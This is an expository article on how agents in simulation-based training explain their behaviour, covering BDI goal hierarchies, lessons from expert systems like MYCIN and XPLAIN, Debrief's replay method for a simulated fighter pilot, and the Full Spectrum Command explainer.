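# Explaining an agent's behaviour from the model that produced it: explainable agents in simulation-based training

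## Simulated characters in training and why they need to explain themselves

Simulation-based training is practice inside a computer-generated scenario. Firefighters, naval officers, infantry commanders and negotiators use it to rehearse work that is dangerous, expensive or awkward to stage for real. Other characters usually act as team members, opponents and bystanders, and much of what the trainee has to learn is how to deal with them. When software runs those characters, a trainee may finish the exercise without knowing why they acted as they did. Work on this problem goes back at least to 1994 and Debrief, a system that reconstructed simulated fighter pilots' reasons for their actions after the event. A Dutch group later drew a character's explanations instead from the same beliefs and goals that produced its actions.

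People sometimes play the other characters, but Harbers, Broekens and colleagues note in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that many of the roles are specialist jobs that only an expert can play, and experts are scarce. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out a character's actions. With agents in the other roles, a trainee can practise at any hour, but can no longer ask the person playing a character why they acted as they did. An instructor could explain the characters' behaviour, but training would then depend on an expert's availability again.

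One such exercise takes place aboard a virtual navy ship. The trainee plays the Officer of the Watch, who is in command when a fire breaks out, and spends about twenty minutes dealing with the fire and the crew. Trainees then hold an after-action review, where they discuss what happened, why, and what to do better. Under the US Army's definition of the review, which Lane, Core and colleagues quote from a 1990 field manual in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, soldiers and their leaders "discover for themselves what happened during the training and why".

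After a live exercise, a commander who wants to know why a team stopped short of a building can usually ask the team. Review software for a simulated exercise typically offers mission statistics, a list of objectives met and missed, and sometimes a replay, which show what happened but very little about why. Suppose the trainee has ordered a unit to advance and the unit halts halfway. Lane and colleagues point out that the unit may be under fire, and that the trainee may have caused the delay earlier by failing to provide cover. The replay shows only that the unit stopped, so a trainee who is new to tactics, with patchy and perhaps mistaken ideas of how units work, has to work out the reason.

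A character's behaviour is harder to learn from when two different faults could have produced it. In a hypothetical exercise, a trainee leads a virtual team and gives an instruction that one team member does not follow. The character may have misunderstood the instruction, or it may have understood and disobeyed, for instance because the order would have sent it into danger. The two cases look identical to the trainee, but the trainee should learn to communicate more clearly after a misunderstanding and to give better or safer instructions after a refusal. A trainee who guesses wrong will practise the wrong thing. More footage would not help, because it would not show how the character interpreted the order or what it was trying to do.

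### Agents with beliefs and goals

How a program was written determines in what sense it is "trying to do" something. Some agents only react. In Boids, Craig Reynolds's 1987 simulation of flocking birds, each bird keeps clear of its neighbours, matches their heading and stays near their average position. The birds have no purpose, so an explanation of the flock has to come from those rules, the starting positions and the surroundings.

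Characters in training usually pursue a task over time and choose between ways of doing it. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer observe in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* that such goal-directed behaviour is more variable and harder to predict than purely reactive behaviour. They also note that the same visible pattern can have different causes. For example, a crowd may start to move because everyone is running towards something or following one leader.

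A common design for goal-directed characters is the BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent. A belief is an entry in the agent's memory about the world, and it can be incomplete or false. A desire, or goal, is a state of affairs that the agent works to bring about. An intention is a plan the agent has adopted. The program runs in a loop: observations update the beliefs, the beliefs determine which goals apply, and the agent adopts a plan for one of them and carries out the next action. The terms are labels for data whose role in the program is roughly that of beliefs and goals in an ordinary account of a person, and using them doesn't require supposing that the program has a mind.

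Designers can arrange the goals in a tree, a goal hierarchy, with the main goal at the top, subgoals below it and executable actions at the bottom. Beliefs decide which branches become active. Trees suit training because the characters' tasks are fairly well defined, and because task analysts already had a method for breaking a job into subtasks. In their guidelines Harbers and colleagues attach to each subtask a condition for taking it up, and then read the tasks as goals and the conditions as beliefs. A small tree for a firefighter could look like this, where every "if" stands for something the agent believes:

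- Handle the incident
  - Extinguish the fire, if there is a fire
    - Use water, if water is available
      - Go to the house
      - Put water on the fire
    - Use foam, if no water is available
  - Save the victim, if there is a victim
    - Go to the house
    - Carry the victim out

The agent detects smoke and the sound of flames, and from these it derives the belief that there is a fire. That belief activates *extinguish the fire*. Because water is available, the agent adopts the plan that uses it, and its first action is to go to the house. If the agent detects a victim, *save the victim* also becomes active, and the designers have ranked it above extinguishing fires.

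The action *Go to the house* appears twice in the tree, once under fighting the fire and once under rescuing the victim. On screen, the firefighter walks up to the house the same way in both cases. A trainee commanding the firefighter would want to know which goal he is pursuing, because a firefighter who hasn't noticed the victim needs an order that one already attempting the rescue doesn't.

### How people account for deliberate behaviour

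That walk has several true explanations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorts explanations by the stance someone takes towards the thing being explained, and Harbers and colleagues summarise three stances from his 1987 book. From the mechanical stance, also known as the physical stance, one explains events by how physical objects act on each other. For example, water leaves the hose because the pump puts it under pressure. From the design stance, one explains a thing by its purpose, so a smoke alarm sounds because its makers built it to warn people of fire. From the intentional stance, one explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, so the firefighter enters the house because she believes that someone is inside and wants to get them out.

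A simulated firefighter's behaviour has three correct explanations: voltages changed in a processor, a programmer wrote the routine that way, and the agent had the goal of reaching the victim. Only the third is useful to trainees. They learn something about firefighting from "I went to the fire truck to fetch a meter that measures the danger of explosion", but not from "I went to the fire truck because my programmer designed me to".

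Psychologists have studied the explanations people give each other. Attribution theory, which goes back to Fritz Heider in 1958 and Harold Kelley in 1967, divides causes into those outside the person, such as the weather, and those inside, such as competence. Bertram Malle objected in 1999 that the theory does not separate what people do on purpose from what happens to them. His own framework has one mode of explanation for unintentional behaviour, a plain cause (she woke up because she heard the alarm), and three for deliberate behaviour.

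- Reasons are the beliefs and goals for which someone acted. He went into the house because he believed a child was there and wanted to get her out.
- Causal history covers where those beliefs and goals came from. He puts victims first because his instructors drilled it into him.
- Enabling factors concern the capabilities that let the action succeed. He got the child out because he was strong enough to carry her.

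Citing only an intention explains little, since "he did it because he meant to" tells the listener nothing new. According to Malle, most explanations of deliberate behaviour are reasons. The modes are less distinct than they appear in the list, though. For causal history, Harbers and colleagues give the example of someone who phones a friend because he knows that the friend appreciates a call on his birthday. This knowledge could equally be classed as a belief on which the caller acted.

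Malle's work suggests that a natural explanation of a simulated character's behaviour would cite a belief, a goal, or both. This assumes that what holds for people also holds for software characters, which is plausible but took user studies to test. People readily take the intentional stance towards anything that moves with apparent purpose, so a character on a fixed script may look as determined to rescue the victim as a BDI agent does. An observer can credit the scripted character with a goal even though the script contains no goal for an explanation to cite.

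### What expert systems had already taught

Builders of medical software faced the problem of programs that could not explain themselves long before anyone tried to question a simulated soldier. An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying rules that its builders collected from specialists. MYCIN, the best-known early expert system, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. When it asked for information, the physician could type WHY to find out the reason for the question. Typing HOW showed how the program had reached a conclusion. According to *Explanation as a primary task in problem solving*, these two queries became the basis of nearly all later explanation facilities.

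Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN has to determine whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are down. The first WHY returns a rule linking this to a suppressed immune system. The second returns a rule linking the immune system to steroid treatment, and the third returns one linking steroids to the bacteria that might be causing the patient's meningitis. MYCIN treated WHY as a request for the rule in which an item appeared and what that rule concluded, so it always answered a question about a rule with another rule.

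Clancey had hoped to teach medical students with these replies, through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and was surprised by how little they helped. His simplest example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule does not include this reason, and MYCIN avoids the drug correctly without it. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that in 1975 he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not see why it was correct. Asking specialists did not always help, because physicians very often could not justify rules that they believed and followed. Practice had long since made the intermediate steps unnecessary for them.

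Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the rule about alcoholism had a lower number. In other places the order reflected a judgement. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial, but the person who wrote the rule had not recorded the reason for that order in the program.

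A trace could also contain far too much. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) worked with an MIT program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. The program's explanation routines translated its code, and the record of what the code had done, into English. The account of one thyroid check listed every operation: the program had added the condition myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the reasons for reduction. Much of this is record-keeping that a physician does without thinking, and Swartout judged it more likely to confuse than to enlighten. The reader had to guess from the 0.67 that the patient would get less of the drug, which was the medically important fact.

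In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program while he answered their questions himself. One of them asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" He could reply that the patient was about to have surgery, which can raise sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not give this explanation. Swartout did not formally analyse the transcripts, so the trials show only the kinds of question that come up. His diagnosis does not depend on them. Just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, a program can run well without the knowledge that justified its steps. The programmer used that knowledge to write the code but did not need to include it.

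Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, in which a second program wrote the digitalis adviser from general medical principles and recorded each step. The explanations came from that record. Neches, Swartout and Moore argued more broadly in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* that failing to represent the knowledge and reasoning behind a design made such systems hard to maintain as well as hard to explain. Paris gives a programming example in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of the project that followed. A conventional adviser on Lisp code might hold the rule "replace setq with setf", but it cannot justify that recommendation unless someone has also stored the fact that setf is more general and so makes a program easier to maintain.

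Paris calls capturing the complete rationale of a system a daunting task. In *Explanations in knowledge systems*, Swartout, Paris and Moore aim more narrowly to capture the aspects of the design that matter for good explanations. Designers then have to predict early what people will ask. A stored justification also does not settle whether a rule is right. By 1993 Clancey thought that any number of rationalisations for or against a rule were possible as circumstances changed. He preferred to treat the justification as a design rationale, the reason someone built a procedure as they did.

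Harbers and colleagues applied the lesson to training: a character's model must contain the information needed to explain its behaviour, even if that information isn't needed to produce it. A programmer could give the firefighter the single rule "if a victim is visible, go to the house" and always get the right behaviour, with nothing in the program about saving anyone. With the goal hierarchy, an explanation can cite the goal *save the victim*. But the hierarchy doesn't include the reason victims rank above buildings. Like MYCIN with the tetracycline rule, the agent can follow this ranking without any representation of the reason behind it.

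## Reconstructing an agent's reasons after the event

If a simulated firefighter wasn't built to explain its actions, someone has to work out afterwards why it went into the burning house. An observer can produce this reconstructed explanation by reasoning from what the character visibly did. Because the character is a program, a second program can also put it back into the same situation, change one detail at a time, and record which changes alter its decision. Debrief used this second approach, called the replay method, but later critics partly treat it as if it worked from visible behaviour alone.

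### Inferring reasons from behaviour alone

Observing an agent is a slow way to answer even a narrow question about it. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, imagine someone trying to find out whether a simulated rifleman checks its rules of engagement (the conditions under which it may shoot) before it fires. When the rules permit the shot, a rifleman that skips the check looks the same as one that makes it, so the observer has to watch repeated runs until the rifleman fires when the rules forbid it.

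An instructor has to reconstruct a trainee's reasons after the event, because a person has no program to read. *Enhancing Human Understanding through Intelligent Explanations*, by Mioch, Harbers and colleagues, describes a prototype automated tutor for the Royal Netherlands Navy. The student studies a still radar picture and picks the vessel that most threatens their own ship, considering each vessel's speed and distance, whether it is inbound and whether it keeps to the shipping lanes. The designers wrote one agent that does this as an expert would, and several deficient agents that each make a typical student mistake, such as ignoring one of the factors. The tutor runs all the agents on the same picture and compares their choices with the student's.

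If the student's choice matches that of one deficient agent and no other, the tutor assumes that the student made that agent's mistake. If it matches only the expert's, the tutor assumes that the student understood the task. Mioch and colleagues admit that the student may have been lucky, and rely on a wrong strategy eventually failing over several exercises. If the choice matches none of the agents', the tutor can explain only why the expert's answer is better.

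A choice is hard to explain when several agents would make it. Suppose the nearest vessel on the screen is also the fastest. A student who looks only at distance will pick it, as will one who looks only at speed, and the expert may too. The tutor can't tell from the answer alone which strategy produced it.

The designers responded by making the student do more that the tutor could observe. They hid information such as the shipping lanes until the student asked for it, and then showed it only briefly. A student who calls up the lanes is evidently checking whether vessels keep to them. The tutor can use a series of such requests to form a hypothesis about the student's strategy, choose the next picture, and predict what the student will look at. The tutor is still inferring the strategy from behaviour, but has more behaviour to observe. The method also depends on someone having anticipated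 the mistake and built an agent that makes it, and Mioch and colleagues expect complex tasks to need many such agents.

Engineers can also keep an explainer separate from the agent it explains. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006), in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, wanted one explanation system that would work with many kinds of agent, so they could not assume that any particular agent would help. In their design, a performing agent flies the simulated aircraft and a separate explanation agent answers the user's questions. The explanation agent has to reconstruct the situation because it has no direct access to the performing agent's decisions, a limitation Taylor and colleagues accepted to keep the system general.

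Their explainer uses much more than flight paths, though. It receives a log of the performing agent's goals and perceptions, among other things. It also uses descriptions written by people, one of air combat in general and one of this agent's design. The design description states, for example, that the goal of intercepting an aircraft serves the goal of carrying out the mission, and it gives the conditions under which the agent adopts the intercept goal. When a user clicks on a goal, the system can therefore report what the goal is for, what made it applicable, and why the agent isn't pursuing the alternatives. These answers are accurate only to the extent that the written description matches the running program. If a programmer changes the conditions for an intercept without updating the description, the explainer will still report the old conditions.

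### How Debrief replays a decision

Debrief explained the behaviour of TacAir-Soar, an artificial fighter pilot. Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993), in *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators*, describe an early stage of the project, which aimed to give navy pilots realistic opponents and partners. They wanted to give the agent the principles behind its tactics as well as the tactics themselves. For example, one tactic is to keep a certain sideways distance from an approaching aircraft's flight path. Jones and colleagues encoded the purpose of this distance instead of a bare rule. The fighter needs room to turn in behind the target for a short-range shot if its long-range and medium-range missiles miss. They noted that an agent with such knowledge might be able to explain its decisions, and planned to add this ability later.

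Debrief explained an agent's decisions differently from earlier explainable expert systems. In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson shared the objections of those systems' builders to using traces of rules as explanations, but he doubted that anyone could write out a fighter pilot's strategies in advance in a form suitable for explanation. How to represent such knowledge was still a research question, and the agent had to perceive, plan and react in real time. He therefore left the agent's decision-making largely unchanged and had Debrief run experiments to find out what the decisions depended on.

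TacAir-Soar and Debrief both run in Soar, a general architecture for problem-solving programs that is also a theory of human cognition. In Soar, a *state* is a set of attributes with values. For example, the attribute "intention" of an approaching aircraft might have the value "known hostile". An *operator* is a step the agent can take, which may be a physical action or a conclusion. A *problem space* holds the states and operators for one kind of goal, such as intercepting an aircraft. The 1993 pilot had between 13 and 17 problem spaces, depending on the simulator. If-then rules, called *productions*, do all the processing.

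When its rules do not determine what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse. Once the subgoal has produced a result, Soar adds a new rule, called a *chunk*, that links the result to the features of the situation on which it depended. The next time those features occur together, the chunk fires and the agent doesn't have to work out the result again.

In Johnson's example mission, the fighter flies a loop on patrol and its radar picks up a bogey, an unidentified aircraft. A surveillance plane, the E2C, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and goes back to its patrol. Afterwards the user asks Debrief for a summary of the mission, selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks for an explanation.

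#### Recording and recalling the situation

Before the mission, a developer gives Debrief a specification of the pilot's working memory, listing the attributes relevant to explanation, the kinds of value they take and how they may change. The developer also marks the operators that users should be able to ask about. The developer does not have to describe how the pilot uses its memory to make decisions, because Debrief determines this automatically.

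During the flight, each time the pilot applies a marked operator, Debrief adds the event to a list and records every attribute that has changed since the previous recorded event. It converts these records into chunks and can then clear them from working memory. A typical run produces several hundred chunks, whereas a full log would be much longer because more than 6,000 productions fire.

Debrief cannot read a chunk directly, because Soar deliberately prevents programs from inspecting their own productions, to reflect the difficulty people have in examining how their memory works. To recall the moment when the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief instead proposes possible values for each attribute, and the chunk it formed at the time fires when the right value is proposed. Debrief assembles the selected values into a copy of the state at that moment. It then stores the copy as another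 chunk, so that it can recall the moment immediately if the user returns to it.

#### Rerunning the decision

Before it changes anything, Debrief reruns the decision on the copy to check that the pilot would choose the same operator. It opens the problem space for intercepts, which it recorded with the event, and disconnects it from the simulator so that the rerun moves no aircraft and fires no missiles. It then lets TacAir-Soar select an operator. Johnson calls this a mental simulation. In the example, the operator is Employ-Weapons, and it is the first one the pilot selects.

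To tell when a rerun has gone differently, Debrief sorts operators into perceptions, conclusions and actions. Employ-Weapons is an action. If the pilot first draws a conclusion, the simulation continues, because the pilot may still use its weapons. If the pilot takes some other action, Debrief stops the simulation and records that action.

The check on the unaltered copy can fail because Debrief saves the changed values only once the pilot has selected an operator, and by then the operator may already have altered the state. When the check fails, Debrief also recalls the state just before and looks for a combination of the two states in which the pilot would select the operator. Debrief did not need to do this for Employ-Weapons.

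#### Deleting one attribute at a time

Debrief next removes a single attribute from the copy and tests the decision again. If the pilot now chooses a different operator, the attribute mattered. When the value of a relevant attribute is an object with its own attributes, such as a bogey, Debrief tests those in the same way. It skips the attributes of irrelevant objects, which keeps the search short.

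The pilot tends to restore an attribute that Debrief has deleted. If Debrief deletes the entry for whether the rules of engagement permit an attack, the pilot may work that out again and attack as before. Debrief has to detect this, or it would mistake a decisive belief for an irrelevant one. It also has to detect when a deletion has left the pilot in a nonsensical state, where the pilot gets stuck without having made a real choice.

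When the pilot chooses another action, that choice also shows what the pilot would have done in a slightly different situation, and Debrief analyses this alternative in the same way. In the example, the alternative to using weapons was to fly closer to the bogey.

For Employ-Weapons the whole analysis took seven mental simulations of altered states: two to establish that the bogey was relevant, and five to find out which of its attributes were. The number is so low because of the chunk that Soar forms when Debrief simulates the selection of Employ-Weapons. Put into English, this chunk reads roughly as follows:

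- If the pilot is carrying out an intercept,
- and there is a bogey, which is the primary threat,
- and the pilot has contact with it,
- and it is known to be hostile,
- and the rules of engagement permit an attack,
- and the pilot has selected an intercept geometry, meaning a path for its approach,
- then Employ-Weapons is applicable.

Debrief can't read this rule, but it can use the result when the rule fires. Suppose the state also included the fuel level, and Debrief deleted it. Fuel isn't one of the rule's conditions, so the rule would still match and immediately give the result that Employ-Weapons is applicable, and Debrief wouldn't need to rerun the pilot. If Debrief deletes the contact with the bogey, the rule no longer matches, and Debrief has to run a mental simulation to find out what the pilot does. Almost every simulation Debrief runs therefore identifies an attribute that mattered.

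The saving can carry over to other questions. If a user asks about a different attack in a similar situation, the old chunks fire again, and Debrief simulates only where the situation differs or the pilot had other reasons. Johnson reported that the chunks speed up explanation within one mission, but left their effect across missions for future experiments.

The same learning process keeps programming detail out of the answer. A chunk links the result directly to the remembered situation and leaves out the pilot's intermediate steps. The user therefore sees no rule numbers or record-keeping like those that cluttered the digitalis program's explanations. Debrief's answer begins "I started using my weapons because the intercept geometry was selected", and continues with other assessments the pilot had made by then.

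Any of these assessments can prompt another question, such as why the pilot in the example believed it had satisfied its rules of engagement. To explain this belief, Debrief searches back to the point where the pilot formed it and tests whether the operator in use then produced it. It may do this by deleting the belief, rerunning the operator and checking whether the belief returns. If it does, Johnson considers the operator "probably responsible". In the example, Debrief answers that the bogey was known to be hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that the E2C had confirmed the identification.

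#### The size and cost of the system

Debrief had thirteen problem spaces and more than 1,700 productions, and a typical session added 500 to 1,000 chunks. It could describe or explain 66 types of event in engagements between one fighter and one or two opponents, using a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases. Johnson added the explanations of beliefs after trials with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots, who kept wanting to question what Debrief had told them.

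According to Taylor and colleagues, Debrief was tightly coupled to the pilot agent and slowed its performance. Core and colleagues rejected Debrief as a model for their own work because it was specific to the AI system that controlled the aircraft. Johnson claimed that the technique was independent of the subject matter, and he planned to use it next in an assistant for operators of NASA's tracking stations. These judgements are compatible. The method does not depend on air combat, and Johnson thought that it did not strictly depend on Soar either. It does need an agent whose decision procedure another program can copy, isolate from the outside world and run again, and few simulations let an explainer added later do this.

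### One action, several possible motives

Harbers and colleagues count Debrief among the systems that do not draw their explanations directly from a character's own model. They write that Debrief determines what a character's beliefs must have been but "does not have access to its actual beliefs". This matters, they argue, because the same action can have different motives. In their example, a firefighter who searches the basement of a house may have decided to do so himself, or his commander may have told him to.

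The argument's first premise is that different motives can lead to the same action, as with the firefighter's walk up to the house. Its second is that the action doesn't show which motive was at work. A man going down the basement stairs looks the same to an onlooker whichever motive he has.

This second premise is most secure for a single action. Someone who watched for longer might notice that a firefighter under orders reports back when he has finished, while one acting on his own initiative moves on to the next room. The naval tutor uses this kind of evidence when it makes students ask for information. But more observation doesn't always help. Harbers and colleagues built two goal hierarchies for a virtual negotiator that generate identical behaviour but different explanations. And a trainee in an after-action review is usually asking about one puzzling action and cannot observe more.

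The remaining premise is that the difference matters to the trainee. If the firefighter went down on his own initiative, his commander might not know he is there and might give an order that endangers him. A trainee playing the commander would presumably remember ordering the search, but he could easily assume that a man in the basement had gone there because of the order, when the man had gone down before hearing it. The lesson would then be to keep better track of his team.

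If this is right, an explanation inferred from behaviour may be sensible and still give the wrong reason. For this reason, the Dutch group drew explanations from the beliefs and goals that generate a character's actions. The premises are sound and are a good argument against relying on visible behaviour alone, but they are a much weaker argument against Debrief.

Suppose two firefighter agents have a replay system like Debrief, and both go down to the basement. One has an order to search it but no belief that anyone is there, while the other believes there is a victim there but has no order. To explain the first agent's action, the system recalls the agent's state, deletes the order, and determines that the agent would no longer go. Deleting the second agent's belief about the victim gives the same result. The trainee therefore receives two different explanations of identical actions, and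 both are correct.

Replay can separate these cases because it uses the character's remembered state and decision procedure as evidence. In the air combat example, the entries "known hostile" and "rules of engagement achieved" are the pilot's own beliefs, in the form TacAir-Soar used to decide. Core and colleagues write that Debrief saves the agent's states, then reruns the agent and selectively changes elements of its state to find the cause of an action. Taylor and colleagues name direct access to the reasoning processes as an advantage of Debrief's design over their own. Saying without qualification that Debrief has no access to the character's actual beliefs is therefore misleading.

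Part of the criticism still holds, because Debrief has a record of the pilot's beliefs but not of which ones the decision depended on. It infers that from the reruns. The inference is usually good, since the reruns use the same procedure that made the decision.

The phrase about what the beliefs "must have been" describes one step of the procedure well. When the recalled state does not reproduce the pilot's choice, Debrief searches for a combination of two remembered states that does. It accepts that combination because it leads to the right action, but this doesn't guarantee that the pilot was ever in exactly that state. In the firefighter example, two different combinations might both lead him to the basement.

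What Debrief can recall also depends on the developer's specification. If the developer of the firefighter left orders off the list of relevant attributes, the copy would not contain the order, and deleting attributes from it could not show that the order mattered. Debrief also reruns the weapons decision inside the problem space for intercepts, so it varies the pilot's view of the situation but keeps the goal of intercepting the bogey fixed. To learn why the pilot had that goal, a user would have to ask about the earlier decision separately.

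### Where replay can miss a reason

Johnson himself pointed out that Debrief may miss the reason when an agent acts because something is *not* the case, since Soar can't always trace a result back through a rule's negative conditions when it forms a chunk. For example, the firefighter uses foam when no water is available. If his memory represents the lack of water only by having no entry for water, the deletion test has nothing to delete. A trainee who asks why the firefighter used foam might then be told only that there was a fire, which would also be true if he had used water.

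A programmer can remedy this by storing an explicit value, such as "unknown", for missing information, as Soar developers already did for other purposes. The firefighter's memory could contain the entry "water: none", which Debrief could delete like any other entry to check whether the choice of foam changes. But the programmer has to anticipate which absences will matter. A firefighter may enter a house partly because the roof hasn't collapsed, the stairs are not blocked and nobody has called him back, and few programmers would give each of these its own entry.

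Another difficulty arises when an agent has two reasons and either would have been enough. Suppose the firefighter searches the basement if his commander has ordered it or if he believes a victim is there, and on this occasion both are true. The table shows what he does in the original situation and in each altered copy. The example illustrates the logic, and Johnson reports no such failure of Debrief.

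| Situation tested | Order to search? | Believes a victim is there? | Searches the basement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As remembered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order deleted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belief deleted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both deleted | No | No | No |

Deleting either the order or the belief that there is a victim changes nothing, because the firefighter still has the other. A test that deletes one attribute at a time, and restores it before trying the next, would therefore find that neither mattered. Yet the last row shows that he would have stayed upstairs with both deleted. Johnson defines critical factors as those whose absence would have changed the outcome, and by that definition neither the order nor the belief was a reason for what he did.

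The result depends on the system restoring each attribute before it deletes the next. If the system left the order out after finding that its removal made no difference, the next deletion would remove the belief as well, and the firefighter would stop. The system would then name the belief as his reason. Had it deleted the belief first, it would have named the order. The explanation the trainee received would therefore depend on the sequence in which the program happened to work through its list.

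Deleting attributes in pairs would expose the problem, but the number of tests rises quickly. A state with 20 attributes needs 20 single deletions and another 190 to cover every pair. If three reasons were each sufficient, detecting them would take another 1,140 tests to cover every group of three. Using chunks would avoid many of the reruns, and a designer who knew which attributes could substitute for one another could test just those. Someone would still have to decide how large a group of attributes to test.

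An action with two reasons doesn't always cause this problem. Harbers and colleagues give the example of a person who leaves a note on a colleague's desk to remind the colleague of something, and so that the colleague will find it. Without the first goal the person wouldn't leave a note, and without the second they could leave it anywhere. A replay would pick up both goals, because deleting either one changes what happens. The basement search is different because either reason alone would be enough to produce it.

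Even the test on pairs cannot always show which reason the agent acted on. Suppose the firefighter's program checks for orders first and looks for signs of a victim only if it finds none. With an order in memory, he goes down because of the order and never considers the victim. Without the order, he would have gone down because of his belief about the victim. His table is identical to that of a firefighter whose program weighs both reasons. A record of the rules that fired during the exercise would distinguish the two firefighters. Debrief does not need a complete record of that kind, and Johnson counted this among its advantages because it saves storage and keeps details of the program out of the answers.

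## Explaining a character's state and explaining its motives

Johnson built Debrief to find out why a pilot had made a decision. Ten years later, the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California built explainers that mostly gave trainees simpler information, such as how much ammunition a platoon had left or what its orders were. This information may not explain why the platoon acted as it did.

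Suppose a trainee commands an infantry company and has ordered a platoon to clear a building. The replay shows one squad standing around the building while another waits nearby. The trainee clicks on a soldier in the squad around the building, and might want to know any of four things:

- What state is the squad in? It has nine soldiers, none of them hurt, and plenty of ammunition.
- What task is it doing? It is securing the building's perimeter.
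- For what reason is it doing that? Its platoon has the goal of clearing the building, and the squad believes that enemies are inside.
- Why does the procedure include this step? Soldiers surround a building before an assault so that the defenders cannot escape or receive help.

A state explanation consists of facts about the squad's condition or current task, while a reason explanation consists of the platoon's goal and the squad's belief about enemies. The purpose of surrounding a building is part of the design rationale.

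When a squad surrounds a building, the explanation "to stop them escaping" may give the squad's own reason or only a design rationale. It is the squad's reason if its program contains the goal of stopping the defenders from escaping and the squad surrounds the building because of that goal. If the program contains only an instruction to surround the building first, the explanation gives the programmer's reason, or the army's, not the squad's, even though the squad looks the same on screen.

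### Full Spectrum Command

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, a training game for infantry captains that the institute built for the US Army with a commercial game developer. The trainee commands about 120 soldiers in a virtual copy of an urban training site at Fort Benning, Georgia. Before the mission, the trainee gives each platoon a task for each phase. During the mission, they see only what a company commander on the ground would see, sometimes from far away. In the after-action review, they can replay everything from above, click on any friendly soldier and pick a question from a menu.

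A trainee's order passes through a lot of software before any soldier acts on it. When a platoon receives the task *clear building*, the program assigns one squad to the perimeter and the rest to the assault. It then divides the assault by floor and then by room, and sends a four-soldier fire team into each room. Another part of the program makes soldiers return fire or take cover. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees who couldn't follow all this would feel that their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for failures that their own orders had caused.

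The explainer works from a log with five types of record:

- a shot, with the shooter, target, weapon, range, chance of a hit and effect
- the creation of a unit, with its size, purpose, leader and task
- a change to a unit, such as a new formation
- the assignment of a task to a unit, with the larger task it belongs to
- a change in a task's status, for example when a squad has secured the perimeter

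A mission lasts between half an hour and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of these records. The explainer first reads through them all and marks casualties, first contacts with the enemy, and the start and end of platoon tasks on a timeline. As the trainee moves through the replay, it keeps track of the state of every unit and task at that moment. To answer a question, it fills in a prepared English sentence. These are the five questions, with the content of the sample answers:

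| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| What is the platoon's mission? | To clear a building, in two steps: secure the perimeter, then assault |
| What is the platoon's mission status? | The mission is active. 1st squad is securing the perimeter, and 2nd squad's assault is waiting |
| How is the platoon task organized? | Into three squads, of 9, 9 and 7 soldiers |
| How many soldiers are in the platoon? | 25, of whom 2 are dead and 1 is wounded |
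| What is the platoon's ammo status? | No ammunition left for heavy weapons, and more than 75% used for light weapons |

All five answers are state explanations. But Harbers and colleagues understate what the system explains when they write that it covers only physical states, such as location and health. The menu has no question about location, and its questions about the mission concern what the platoon is trying to do. A trainee who learns that clearing a building consists of a perimeter and an assault can work out why the squad is outside.

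The program also contained information that could have been used to give reasons the menu didn't offer. The log recorded which larger task each task belonged to, so the explainer could have reported that 1st squad was securing the perimeter in order to clear the building. Each task also had preconditions that had to hold before a unit could start it. If the trainee had been able to ask why 2nd squad was waiting, a correct answer would have been that 1st squad had not yet secured the perimeter.

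Early versions answered questions about squads and fire teams. Van Lent and colleagues removed these questions, partly to keep the trainee's attention on the platoons, which a company commander directs, and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match army doctrine. The developers had departed from doctrine in places because experts disagreed about how to interpret it and time was short. A trainee would not have noticed these departures by watching the soldiers, but could have when a squad listed the steps it was carrying out.

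There is no sign that the removed answers were inaccurate. They described a procedure that a captain shouldn't learn. Correcting the procedure would have solved the underlying problem, but removing the questions was presumably much less work. Removing them also meant that instructors could no longer discover the departures by questioning a squad.

The system could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" The task for clearing a building specifies that the perimeter comes first, and the soldiers follow this sequence by rote. Nobody had entered the purpose of the sequence in the program, just as MYCIN contained nothing about what tetracycline does to children's teeth. Neither a more detailed log nor Debrief's method of deleting something and running the decision again would have helped. With the perimeter rule deleted, the platoon might assault the building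 at once, which would show that the rule mattered but not why anyone had written it.

One remedy was to write the motive into every task, but van Lent and colleagues thought this unwieldy because someone would have to rewrite the motive whenever a task changed. They preferred to generate behaviour and explanations from the same source. They also planned a study of the explainer, since the army's 2003 evaluation of the game had not reported on it.

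### Connecting one explainer to several simulators

The institute intended its next explainer to work with more than one simulator. In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues describe how they connected it to Full Spectrum Command and to the OneSAF Objective System, a tactical simulator then under development.

The design centres on a database, which developers load with definitions of everything the characters can do, the scenario (the soldiers, their equipment, their orders and their rules of engagement), and a log of the exercise. The trainee chooses a character, a moment and a question. The explainer looks up the answer in the database and fits it into an English sentence, while a dialogue manager tracks earlier questions so characters don't repeat themselves. Developers can keep this structure for a new simulator, but they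 have to write a new import program, specify the questions, and add wording for the answers.

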